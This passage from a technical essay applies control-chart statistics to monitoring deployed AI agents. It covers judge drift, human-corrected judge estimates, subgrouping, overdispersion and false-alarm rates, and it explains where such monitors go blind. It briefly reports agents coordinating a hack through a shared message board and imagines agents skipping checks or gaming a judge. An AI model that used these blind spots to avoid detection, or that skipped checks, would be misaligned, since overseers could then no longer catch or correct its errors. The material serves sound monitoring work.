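A judge that gives almost everything the same score would produce a steady control chart, which a team could easily mistake for evidence that the agent is steady. The Mistral model's scores still distinguished between code reviews, so teams have to test a judge on their own kind of task. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls on a fixed set of reference items before switching judges.

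Human reviewers are also an imperfect reference. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average agreement between human annotators was a kappa of 0.801, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from their accuracy.

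### When the judge changes and the agent does not

Suppose a judge decides whether each trajectory contains an error. Its sensitivity is another name for its recall, and its specificity is 1 minus its false-alarm rate per trajectory. If a share *p* of trajectories contain an error, then

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

| | True error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
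|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 3.8% |
| Real errors double | 2% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 4.5% |
| Judge raises more false alarms | 1% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 4.8% |
| Judge misses more errors | 1% | 0.40 | 0.97 | 3.4% |

Real errors initially contribute only 0.8 points of the 3.8% observed rate, and false alarms contribute the rest. Error-free trajectories outnumber those with errors by 99 to 1, so a one-point fall in specificity raises the observed rate more than doubling the real errors does. At 100,000 trajectories a day, the control limits are only 0.18 points either side of 3.8%. Either change would trigger an alarm on the first day, and the chart would not show which had happened.

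The last row is more worrying. The judge has lost half its recall and the observed rate has fallen, so the chart would signal an improvement, which a busy team is unlikely to investigate.

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, a team can work backwards to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

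*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

At the starting point this gives (0.0377 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 1%, which is correct. But if specificity slips to 0.96 and the team still uses 0.97, the formula gives 2.3%, so the team will wrongly conclude that errors have more than doubled. To keep the estimate of specificity up to date and accurate to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 4,500 error-free trajectories each time. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels narrow the uncertainty to a range ten percentage points wide, which may be enough for comparing two chatbots but is far too wide for measuring an error rate of 1%.

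A change in the agent can also change the judge's accuracy. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system is better by two percentage points. If the judge is three points less likely to recognise a good answer when the new version wrote it, the measured effect is a decline of a quarter of a point. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. For the same reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of human labels can calibrate a judge for two different models.

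To check whether the judge has changed, Li has the current judge re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, at regular intervals. A change in the agent can't affect the anchors, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. Using 200 anchors, with one re-scoring for every five new items, Li's procedure detected a real switch between two Gemini models in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every twenty new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

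Too few anchors can also produce the wrong diagnosis. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the procedure using the small set attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the main monitor raised its alarm long before the anchors had provided enough evidence. A team acting on that diagnosis might roll back an agent that was working well.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human checks

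Anchors can show that the judge has changed, but they don't give the agent's current error rate. To estimate that rate, a team needs people to check some of the agent's recent work. Prediction-powered monitoring combines a few of these human checks with many of the judge's verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this method.

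1. The team estimates a baseline error rate from a period when the agent was performing acceptably, and chooses how large an increase it will tolerate. The tolerance does the same job as the acceptable level on an acceptance chart.
2. In each new period, the judge scores a large batch of trajectories. People check a small random sample, and the judge scores that sample too.
3. The team takes the judge's error rate for the large batch and corrects it by the difference between the human rate and the judge's rate in the sample. Suppose the judge flags 4.8% of 10,000 trajectories. In a sample of 500 it flags 24, also 4.8%, while people find 5 errors, or 1.0%. The corrected estimate is 4.8% + (1.0% − 4.8%) = 1.0%.
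4. The team averages the corrected estimates since monitoring began and calculates a lower confidence bound for that average. The formula for the bound remains valid however often the team looks at it.
5. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound is higher than the upper bound for the baseline rate plus the tolerance.

The third step protects against drift in the judge. If specificity falls by a point, the judge's rate rises by about the same amount in the batch and in the sample, so the increases cancel out on average. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the team chooses, even with a bad judge, which only makes the monitor slower. To limit this delay, Zhang and colleagues multiply the judge's figures by a weight, calculated from earlier periods, that is close to zero when the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the human ones. Their method builds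 on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which relies on true labels alone and can use labels that arrive late.

Adding unlabelled cases has so far sped up detection only modestly. Zhang and colleagues tested a question-answering model with one human label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. Better judges shortened the delay, and with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450.

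GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python library that implements the method, shows that the method can be slow to raise an alarm. In its simulation, people check 20 of 100 conversations each week, and the team tolerates a hallucination rate of up to 30%. The true rate starts at 28% and begins to climb after week 15. The alarm comes in week 38, when the true weekly rate is already about 55%. The delay is partly because the monitor averages over the whole period, so the early good weeks dilute the recent bad ones. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* reports other simulations, in which the method detects sudden changes faster than human labels alone. Those simulations keep the judge's bias constant, so they don't test how well the method protects against judge drift.

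Rare errors reduce the benefit further. When 1% of trajectories contain errors, the best weight for the judge at the starting point of the table is about 0.2, which saves only about one human check in six. At full weight, the judge's false alarms would make the estimate's variance about three times that of an estimate from human checks alone.

A team needs only about a third as many human checks as with a purely random sample if it spends about a quarter of them on trajectories that the judge flagged, then weights the results to reflect how common flags are. The recommendation system described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses a similar scheme. Each week people review about 300 explanations, drawn in fixed proportions from those that the judge approved, sent for revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer items. The reviewers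 also find faults that the judge's instructions don't cover, which no measure of agreement would reveal.

### Checking what the judge approves

Human reviewers find the most errors per hour by reading flagged trajectories, but they also need to check some that weren't flagged. Schultzberg's study, published in October 2026, shows what can go wrong when nobody checks the cases that look good.

Schultzberg analyses a rule for deciding which changes to release. Suppose a company wants to improve a customer-support agent. It can test each change with an offline evaluation, in which a judge scores the agent's replies to a stored set of tasks. But the company's goal is for customers to get their problem solved without a hand-off to a human and without contacting the company again within seven days. Measuring this requires an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users. The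 rule saves time by releasing changes with a large gain in the evaluation, dropping those with a large loss, and running A/B tests only on the changes in between.

Under this rule, the company no longer measures outcomes for the changes it releases based on the evaluation. In Schultzberg's simulation, 150 candidate changes arrive in each period, and the rule should keep the share of released changes that fail to help customers below 10%. From the seventh period on, gains in the evaluation beyond a certain point make the outcome worse, as could happen if developers learned to please the judge. The company still releases about 19 changes per period, but 31% of them now either do not help or do harm.

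A monitor that tracked the outcomes of the remaining A/B tests detected the break in 1.7% of runs and raised a false alarm before the break in 4.7%, so the absence of an alarm was practically no evidence that no break had occurred. The changes still going to A/B tests mostly had moderate gains, for which the old relationship largely held. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released without one, the monitor detected the break in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began.

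The exact figures will not carry over to a real company, because Schultzberg designed the break and 40% is a large share of releases to audit. The mechanism will carry over, because it requires only that people stop measuring outcomes where the proxy looks good. A team does this when it sends only flagged trajectories to reviewers. It can then measure the judge's precision but not its recall, and errors that the judge approves can multiply without showing up on any chart.

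Schultzberg also applied the rule to 183 headline tests from the website Upworthy. A judge rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Differences in the rating accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, and the rule correctly sent every headline to an A/B test. This mismatch was easy to detect because clarity and clicks are plainly different goals. A judge that rewards polite, thorough replies from a support agent may have a similar problem that is harder to notice.

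### Are outcomes always the better variable?

For a support agent with thousands of conversations a day and a seven-day outcome, results like these probably do justify monitoring outcomes wherever possible and treating everything else as a poor substitute. Outcomes are what people care about, and a team that measures them doesn't need a theory of which behaviour leads to harm. However, this approach is wrong for many of the errors that matter most.

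Some outcomes arrive too late to catch a faulty model update on the day it goes live. If the ticket agent's team waits 30 days to see whether each fix holds, the agent will have handled another 6,000 tickets before the results for the first day are complete. Waiting seven days would cut that to 1,400 tickets but, going by the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, would miss about half of the errors. A judge or a behavioural check might catch the faulty update on the first day.

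Some outcomes are too rare to monitor by sampling. If one trajectory in 100,000 deletes a customer's data, a random review of 300 trajectories a week would include a deletion about once every six years. Customers will report most deletions to the company, but a chart of their complaints would be as slow to show a change in the deletion rate as a chart of the deletions themselves.

When harm is irreversible, an outcome variable records it too late to help the person affected. A fixed rule against deleting customer data relies on a behavioural variable, so software can apply it before the command runs and make the agent wait for a person's approval.

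Outcomes also depend on luck. If one business applicant in 500 is fraudulent, an agent that approves everyone without checking will be right 99.8% of the time, and the first fraud may take months to come to light. If the agent goes from skipping 5% of its checks to skipping half, a chart of skipped checks will signal within a day, while the outcomes look unchanged. For this error, skipped checks are the better variable to monitor, even though they are further from the harm.

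The best variable for an alarm is therefore usually the one closest to the harm that can still be measured in time for someone to act. Outcomes known too late for an alarm can still be used to test the faster variables. Every few months, a team can test whether trajectories with skipped checks led to more fraud or more repairs, and drop the variable if they did not. The faulty barcode tool suggests that some variables will fail this test. For errors as rare as deletions, there may never be enough cases to run it. The team then has to rely on understanding how the harm comes about, which is clear when an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's files.

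## Grouping observations so that real changes show

A team that has chosen a variable still has to decide which trajectories to combine into each plotted point. The ticket agent's chart combined each day's tickets, mainly for convenience. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2021) note in *A Review of Some Sampling and Aggregation Strategies* that grouping by fixed time intervals is very common. The choice matters because many control charts estimate ordinary variation from the differences within groups, then use that estimate to set limits on the differences between groups. If the groups are poorly chosen, real faults can stay inside the limits.

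### Rational subgroups, batches and random samples

A rational subgroup is a group of observations chosen so that an assignable cause appears as a difference between groups, not within them. For measurements such as weights or durations, the limits for the group averages are

overall average ± 3 × (standard deviation within groups) / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of observations in each group. Anything that increases the standard deviation within groups therefore widens the limits. To form a rational subgroup, a team needs to know which conditions affect the process and keep them as similar as possible within each group. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that having more than one observation per group isn't enough.

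A batch is a set of items made or processed together. Using batches as subgroups can make the control limits too narrow or too wide, according to Minitab's *How could you benefit from between within control charts*. If a customer uploads 300 nearly identical invoices at once, the agent will probably treat them all alike, so the variation within that batch is a poor guide to how much the agent's work normally varies between uploads.

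Random sampling, by contrast, is meant to estimate the average of a whole population. A random sample of 500 trajectories from one week gives a fair estimate of that week's failure rate. But if somebody edited the system prompt on Wednesday, the sample mixes trajectories from before and after the edit, so the change falls inside the group. A team that can't check every trajectory can still sample at random within each rational subgroup, for example by checking 50 trajectories from each day.

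### Several filling heads on one machine

The classic example of bad grouping involves a machine that fills six bottles of beer at a time, each from its own head. Keller and Pyzdek (2014), in *Rational subgroup sampling*, describe an inspector who measures one bottle from each head every hour and treats the six as a subgroup. The heads differ slightly in nozzle size or pressure, so most of the variation within each subgroup comes from permanent differences between heads. These differences don't affect how the average varies from hour to hour, but they widen its control limits.

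*Lecture # 23* (Sutherland, 2005) gives figures for four machines whose outputs each have a standard deviation of 1 but different averages. Because the averages differ, the range within a group of four (the largest reading minus the smallest) averages 6. A standard formula estimates the standard deviation by dividing this figure by 2.059, the average range of four normal readings with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is about 2.9, almost three times the true figure for any machine. The limits for the group average are therefore 4.4 units from the centre line instead of the correct 1.5.

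Suppose the machine with the highest readings drifts up by 4 units. The group average rises by only 1, well inside the limits. The range grows from about 6 to about 10, still below its upper limit of 13.7, so neither chart signals. A separate chart for that machine, with limits 3 units from its average, would signal on about 84% of readings.

Bad grouping can make a process appear to have improved when it hasn't. In Keller (2011), *Subgroup Formation Concerns*, a cosmetics manufacturer grouped nail-polish bottles from three filling heads, and the averages stayed very close to the centre line. The process seemed to have become less variable, but the range chart showed no reduction. Keller and Pyzdek remedy this by setting the limits from the differences between successive group averages. These limits have the right width, but in Sutherland's example the faulty machine would still trigger a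 signal on only about 16% of points, because the other three machines dilute the shift.

The same mistake is easy to make with an agent's nightly test suite. Suppose the agent passes 50 easy tasks 98% of the time and 50 hard tasks 2% of the time, so it passes 50 of the 100 tasks on an average night. The p-chart formula gives a standard error of 5 tasks and a lower limit of 35, but the real standard deviation is only 1.4, because the same tasks return every night. If a bad prompt edit makes the agent fail ten more of the easy tasks, the total drops to 40 and the chart doesn't signal. Limits based on the real variation would be about 46 and 54.

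The formula's error depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this share by giving agents the same tasks repeatedly. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, it ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model. For pass-or-fail scores on a fixed suite, a value of 0.304 would make the p-chart's limits about 20% too wide, and 0.774 would make them about twice as wide as they should be.

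### Five ways to group trajectories

| Group by | Assignable cause this can reveal | Assignable cause this can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | A fault in one kind of work, such as a misread refund rule | A slight decline in all work, spread thinly over many charts |
| Model version | A worse new version, while the old one is still running | A fault in one tool, which affects both versions alike |
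| Tool set | An expired password or a changed interface | A badly worded prompt, which affects work with every tool |
| Customer | One customer's unusual data or settings | A general decline too small to show up in one customer's traffic |
| Time | An outage, or a change released to everybody at once | A fault confined to a small share of the traffic |

Most dashboards group observations by time by default, which can hide differences between platforms. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this bug and two others produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together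 looked like "random, inconsistent degradation".

Anthropic published no failure rates, but suppose that requests normally fail 2% of the time and misrouted ones 10%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.06 percentage points, far too little to notice in 10,000 requests a day. The 80 misrouted requests would produce about eight failures instead of the usual one or two, and a chart for that type of server would probably signal on the first day.

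The company had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a prompt instruction to write less. Each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. A chart that separated resumed sessions from the rest might have isolated the bug, but nobody had a reason to make one until they suspected the cause.

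A team can't draw every useful chart in advance, but it can record each trajectory's model version, prompt version, tools, server, customer and time. *The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping*, a chapter in a textbook on control charts, notes that people can combine detailed data later but can't split up data they stored only as totals.

### Pooled and separate charts

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 trajectories a day. Routine work makes up 95% of them and fails 2% of the time. The other 5% change payments and fail 4% of the time. The table compares an ordinary day with three possible changes.

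| | Routine failures | Payment failures | Pooled failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 190 of 9,500 | 20 of 500 | 2.1% |
| Payment failure rate doubles | 190 of 9,500 | 40 of 500 | 2.3% |
| Payment work grows to 40% of traffic | 120 of 6,000 | 160 of 4,000 | 2.8% |
| Payment failure rate doubles, but payment work shrinks to 2% | 196 of 9,800 | 16 of 200 | 2.1% |

The pooled rate has a standard error of √(0.021 × 0.979 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points, so its upper limit is about 2.5%. When the payment failure rate doubles, the pooled rate rises to 2.3% and usually stays below the limit. The chart then signals on about 6% of days, so the team waits about 16 days on average for a signal. In that time, the agents fail at more than 300 extra payment changes.

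A separate payments chart has a centre line of 4%, a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 0.88 points, and an upper limit of 6.6%. If the true rate rises to 8%, the observed rate has about an 87% chance of crossing that limit on the first day, by the normal approximation. The separate chart uses only a twentieth of the data but detects the change much better, because 9,500 routine trajectories no longer dilute it.

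When payment work grows to 40% of traffic, the pooled chart raises false alarms instead. Neither failure rate has changed, but the pooled rate rises to 2.8% and crosses the limit on about 95% of days. An engineer who looks for a fault in the agent won't find one. The company may still want to know that it now has 160 failed payment changes a day instead of 20, but a chart of payment volume would show the cause much more directly.

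In the last row, payment changes fail twice as often, but there are fewer of them, so the pooled rate barely moves.

A team can keep a pooled chart and adjust it for the mix of work. Each day it calculates how many failures to expect if every type of task fails at its usual rate, then plots the difference between the actual and expected numbers. For the day with 40% payment work, the expected number is 6,000 × 0.02 + 4,000 × 0.04 = 280, with limits at about 231 and 329, so the false alarm disappears. Hospitals use a similar method, called risk adjustment, to allow for how ill their patients were before comparing death rates. The adjustment doesn't help with the doubled payment failure rate, which only the separate chart catches. On a day with the usual mix, the pooled chart's upper limit is still about 253 failures, well above the 230 that occurred.

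### Trajectories that fail together

The p-chart's assumption that failures are independent rarely holds for agents, because their trajectories usually share a model, a system prompt and a set of tools. One bad prompt edit or one outage can make thousands of trajectories fail together. Retries and follow-up requests also link failures. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat a deployed model's interactions as a dependent process, in which earlier results influence later prompts. Even separate sandboxes don't guarantee independence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluator METR, that supposedly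 isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated a hack through a shared message board.

Dependence reduces the amount of information in the data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. If observations come in clusters of average size *m*, and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

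Suppose 10,000 trajectories come from 100 customers, each of whom uploads 100 similar tasks a day, and that ρ is only 0.01. The effective sample size is then about 5,000. The true standard error is 41% larger than the formula gives, so the intended three-sigma limits are actually 2.1-sigma limits. About 3% of points from an unchanged process will fall outside them, instead of 0.27%.

Test results for language models show how large this effect can be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for related questions. Allowing for them made the standard error 1.88 times as large on a test that asks the same maths questions in many languages. On two reading tests, which ask several questions about each passage, the ratios were 1.10 and 3.05. A ratio of 3.05 means that the answers contain about a ninth as much information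 as the same number of independent answers.

Sometimes a team can avoid the problem by counting events that are closer to independent. If an outage stops 300 trajectories, the team can count one incident instead of 300 failures. A chart of incidents has more accurate control limits, but it doesn't show how many customers each incident affected, so the team should record that too.

### Limits that are too narrow

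The most troublesome dependence affects a whole day at once. Suppose that the true failure rate isn't fixed at 2.1% but varies a little from day to day, with a standard deviation τ, because of server load, the difficulty of the tasks or other common causes. The variance of the plotted rate then has two components:

variance of daily rate = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + τ².

More traffic reduces sampling variation but not the day-to-day variation in the underlying rate, which has standard deviation τ. If τ is 0.2 percentage points and there are 10,000 trajectories a day, about 8% of ordinary days fall outside the p-chart's limits. With 100,000 trajectories a day, the limits shrink to 0.14 points either side of the centre line, and about half of ordinary days fall outside them. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion. In an example from JMP with only 4,072 to 6,336 items in each group,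 14 of 20 points lie outside the ordinary limits.

To correct the limits, a team can estimate both components of the variance from its baseline data. It calculates the variance of the daily rates and subtracts the average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to get τ². It then adds the two components and sets the limits three standard deviations from the centre line, using the square root of that sum as the standard deviation. In the example with 10,000 trajectories, this raises the upper limit from 2.5% to 2.8%.

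David Laney's p′-chart (pronounced "p prime"), introduced in 2002, makes a similar correction and also handles days with different amounts of traffic. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter from the same control-chart textbook, sets out the steps:

1. Calculate the overall proportion *p̄* and the ordinary standard error σᵢ for each period.
2. Express each period's proportion *p*ᵢ as a number of standard errors from the centre, *z*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)/σᵢ.
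3. Take the absolute difference between each *z* and the one before it, average these differences, and divide by 1.128 to get σ*z*. (For two independent readings from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference is 1.128.)
4. Set the limits at *p̄* ± 3σᵢσ*z*.

If there is no extra variation, σ*z* is about 1 and the chart is an ordinary p-chart. The chapter applies the method to twenty weeks of data from emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service, which saw about 280,000 patients a week, 95.3% of them within four hours. The ordinary limits are roughly 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks lie outside them. The published figures give a σ*z* of about 10.6, which widens the limits to roughly 94.0% and 96.6%, so all 20 weeks fall inside them.

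Laney's method removes the false alarms by assuming that the usual differences between weeks are common-cause variation, which may be wrong. You can't tell from the weekly figures alone whether swings between 94.6% and 96.2% were unavoidable or came from staffing problems that a manager could have fixed. Similarly, if an agent's team edits the system prompt every morning and each edit changes the failure rate, the method will treat those changes as routine. A team should therefore look for the source of the extra variation before widening the limits. If the source is a changing mix of tasks, adjusting for the mix removes the false alarms without making the chart less sensitive.

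Laney's method can also set the limits too narrow when neighbouring days resemble each other (positive autocorrelation). For example, an unresolved tool fault may raise the failure rate for a week. Successive points then differ less than points far apart, so the third step underestimates the variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, the estimate is about 71% of the true standard deviation, and about 3.4% of ordinary days fall outside the limits. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to predict each point from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors. They recommend fitting the prediction model on one part of the baseline data and setting the limits on another. *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (2021) offers a newer method for proportions whose expected level and sample size both vary, and it avoids some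 of the problems of common charts.

### The cost of finer groups

A separate payments chart works well, but splitting the data further, by customer, tool and model version, leaves fewer observations in each group. It also creates more charts to maintain, and each one adds its own false alarms.

The objection is only partly right, because finer groups make faults confined to part of the traffic easier to detect and general faults harder. Suppose a fault raises the failure rate in only a share *s* of the traffic. If failure rates are otherwise similar, giving that share its own chart multiplies the shift, measured in standard errors, by 1/√*s*, or about 4.5 for 5% of traffic. (The factor is 3.3 in the payments example because payment failures are more frequent and so vary more.) But if a fault affects all traffic equally, splitting the data into *k* equal groups divides the shift on each chart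 by √*k*.

Suppose the 500 daily payment changes come equally from ten customers. Each customer normally has two failures a day, and seven would exceed the upper limit. If the failure rate doubles for every customer, each customer's chart signals on only about 10% of days, compared with 87% for the payments chart. If it doubles for one customer, total payment failures rise from 20 to 22 a day, which the payments chart will almost never detect. That customer's own chart will usually detect the change sooner, though it still takes about ten days on average.

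Very small groups also make the formula unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. A team can calculate limits directly from the binomial distribution, but this corrects only the false-alarm rate and doesn't add the information that small groups lack. *The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping* suggests at least five events per group as a working rule. Payments, with 20 failures a day, meet it easily, while a single customer would need three-day groups.

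Longer periods can hide real changes. In the same chapter, monthly counts of a hospital infection show one extreme value and one lasting improvement, but combining the months in pairs hides both signals. The chapter recommends collecting data at least as often as the changes that people want to detect. Groups can also be too narrow. If someone weighs themselves three times each morning and sets limits from the differences between those three readings, normal changes from day to day will look like signals. If an agent attempted the same ticket three times each morning, with a new ticket every day, limits set this way would have the same problem because they would leave out the differences between tickets.

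A team can choose groups by listing the faults it most wants to catch and working out which trajectories each would affect. A kind of work is worth charting separately if a fault could be confined to it, its failures are serious, and there are enough of them to detect a change in time. Payment changes meet all three conditions. A new model version is also worth a separate chart during a gradual release, although it may need a new baseline. Most other differences need only a label. SAS distinguishes subgrouping, which determines the control limits, from marking points by machine or operator, which helps people find the cause. After a signal, the team can use labels to break the failures down by customer, tool or server without maintaining a chart for each.

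The team should also keep an overall chart, adjusted for the mix of tasks, because it is the most sensitive to small faults that affect everything. Factories with several filling heads face the same choice, and Liu, MacKay and Steiner (2008), in *Monitoring Multiple Stream Processes*, propose charts for detecting changes both in the overall average and in individual streams. The company in the example could reasonably start with one adjusted chart for all 10,000 trajectories and one for payments. If investigations keep tracing failures to one customer or tool, the company can add a chart for that group.

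## How many false alarms a monitor will raise

Every chart a team adds will sometimes signal when nothing has changed. Control-chart theory predicts how often, if its assumptions hold. The false alarm rate determines how much work a monitor creates. It also affects how many real problems people find, because investigators who receive more alarms than they can check will leave some real ones unread.

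### The average run length

Suppose an unchanged process has a probability α of putting any given point outside the control limits, and the points are independent. The average run length (ARL) includes the point that signals, so the first point always counts as one. If it doesn't signal, which has probability 1 − α, the expected wait from there is the same as it was at the start. So

ARL = 1 + (1 − α) × ARL,

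and solving this gives ARL = 1/α. With three-sigma limits and normal data, α is 0.0027, so an unchanged process produces a false alarm about once every 370 points.

Waits vary widely around that average, and short ones are more common than long ones. Half of such charts raise a false alarm by the 257th point. A chart with one point a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in its first year.

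The ARL is a number of points, so the time it covers depends on how often the team plots one. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that plots 30 points an hour, so 370 points take 12.3 hours. With the same ARL of 370, an agent chart that plotted fresh data every minute would raise about four false alarms a day. It therefore makes sense to choose the time between false alarms first and work back to α. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention a project that monitored mosquito counts linked to dengue fever. The analysts accepted one false alarm every ten years, which meant an ARL of 10 for yearly data and 120 for monthly data.

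### What extra rules cost

A three-sigma chart is slow to detect small changes. If the process average moves by one standard error, each point has only a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, so the chart takes about 44 points to signal. Many teams therefore add runs rules, which look for patterns among points inside the limits. The best known come from a 1956 handbook by Western Electric, the Bell telephone system's manufacturing company. Under these rules, a chart signals if

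- one point is more than three standard errors from the centre line;
- two of three successive points are more than two standard errors away on the same side;
- four of five successive points are more than one standard error away on the same side; or
- eight points in a row are on the same side.

Each rule adds its own false alarms. Champ and Woodall (1987) showed how to calculate the combined effect exactly in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*. Durtka's (2018) *Simulation Study of Average Run Lengths in Statistical Process Control* reproduces values from their work, in which adding the two-of-three rule reduces the ARL of an unchanged process from 370 to 225, and using all four rules reduces it to about 92. (Analyse-it's software documentation page *shewhart control chart rules* gives 91.75, while *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control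 Charts with Applications* (2010) cites 94.75.) A team that switches on all four rules in its charting software will get about four times as many false alarms as before.

The two-of-three rule raises more false alarms, but it shortens the wait to detect a shift of one standard error from 44 points to 20. Narrowing the limits until false alarms were equally frequent would shorten the wait only to about 31 points, so the rule is the better choice at that false-alarm rate.

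Runs rules can also replace the three-sigma rule. Klein, in *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*, proposes signalling only when two successive points fall beyond the same limit. If *p* is the chance that a point falls above the upper limit, and the chance of falling below the lower one is the same, then

ARL = (1 + *p*) / (2*p*²).

Limits at 1.78 standard errors bring this back to 370, and the chart detects a shift of one standard error in about 26 points. But the chart cannot signal before the second point, so on a daily chart of an agent's failures, even a complete outage would go unreported for a day.

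### Estimated limits and skewed data

The figure of 370 holds only if the team knows the true average and spread of an unchanged process. In practice, the team estimates both from a baseline, and a small error in the spread can change the ARL greatly. With fifty daily values, the estimated standard deviation is typically about 10% too high or too low. If it is 10% too low, limits meant to be at three sigma are really at 2.7 and the ARL falls to 144, whereas an estimate 10% too high raises the ARL to over 1,000.

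Two teams with identical agents could therefore get false alarms at very different rates from the same chart. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reviews how much data would prevent this. The traditional advice was 20 to 40 groups of about five observations. A later recommendation was about 100 groups of five, but that only ensures that the average performance across many users is as intended. Some charts need several thousand observations before an individual user can rely on them. Since few teams have that much stable data, the paper favours widening the limits so that the ARL has, say, a 90% or 95% chance of being at least the chosen minimum.

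Skewed data cause a different problem. Task durations are usually skewed, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. If individual durations follow an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the upper three-sigma limit is four times the mean. The chance of exceeding it is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, which gives an ARL of 55 instead of 370. The lower limit is negative, so the chart can never signal that tasks have become suspiciously short, as they might if an agent stopped running its tests.

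Averaging several observations helps, but often less than people expect. Durtka simulated a chart with the two-of-three rule and found an ARL of 183 for a right-skewed distribution and 123 for a symmetrical one with heavy tails, compared with 225 for normal data. In the skewed case, a small downward shift made signals slightly rarer than no shift. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend setting the limits at percentiles of the actual distribution. For the exponential durations, this would move the upper limit from 4 times the mean to 6.6 times and give the chart a usable lower limit. Estimating such extreme percentiles takes thousands of observations, unless the team is confident about the shape of the distribution.

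### Looking again and again

Each point on a daily chart uses new data, but many dashboards show running totals, and an engineer has another chance of seeing a false alarm each time they refresh one. If they test a running total at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced checks and 19% after ten, and it keeps rising with more checks.

Some newer monitors, including the prediction-powered kind, limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to a chosen α. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls such monitors α-valid. A Shewhart chart can't meet this standard, because an unchanged process will eventually cross any fixed limits.

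The guarantee depends on the assumption that observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a monitor of this kind to decide when to adjust a forecasting system. On artificial data that met the assumption, the monitor fired in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five real data streams, including weather and road traffic, it fired in all 135 runs, when a 5% limit should have allowed about 7.

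Some of those alarms may have been correct, because Han and Qu don't claim that the real streams never changed. They therefore ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs. Something in the system's own operation had broken the assumption, but the experiment doesn't show which part. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) reports the same pattern in other experiments, where a monitor that assumed independent data raised alarms on all 180 streams, typically within 167 steps.

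The alarms also did damage on the weather stream, where each one triggered an automatic adjustment and repeated adjustments made the system unstable. With one forecasting model, the peak error was twelve times as large as without the monitor. A team that lets software edit an agent's prompt or roll back its model after every alarm could cause similar instability.

### Is a control chart a hypothesis test?

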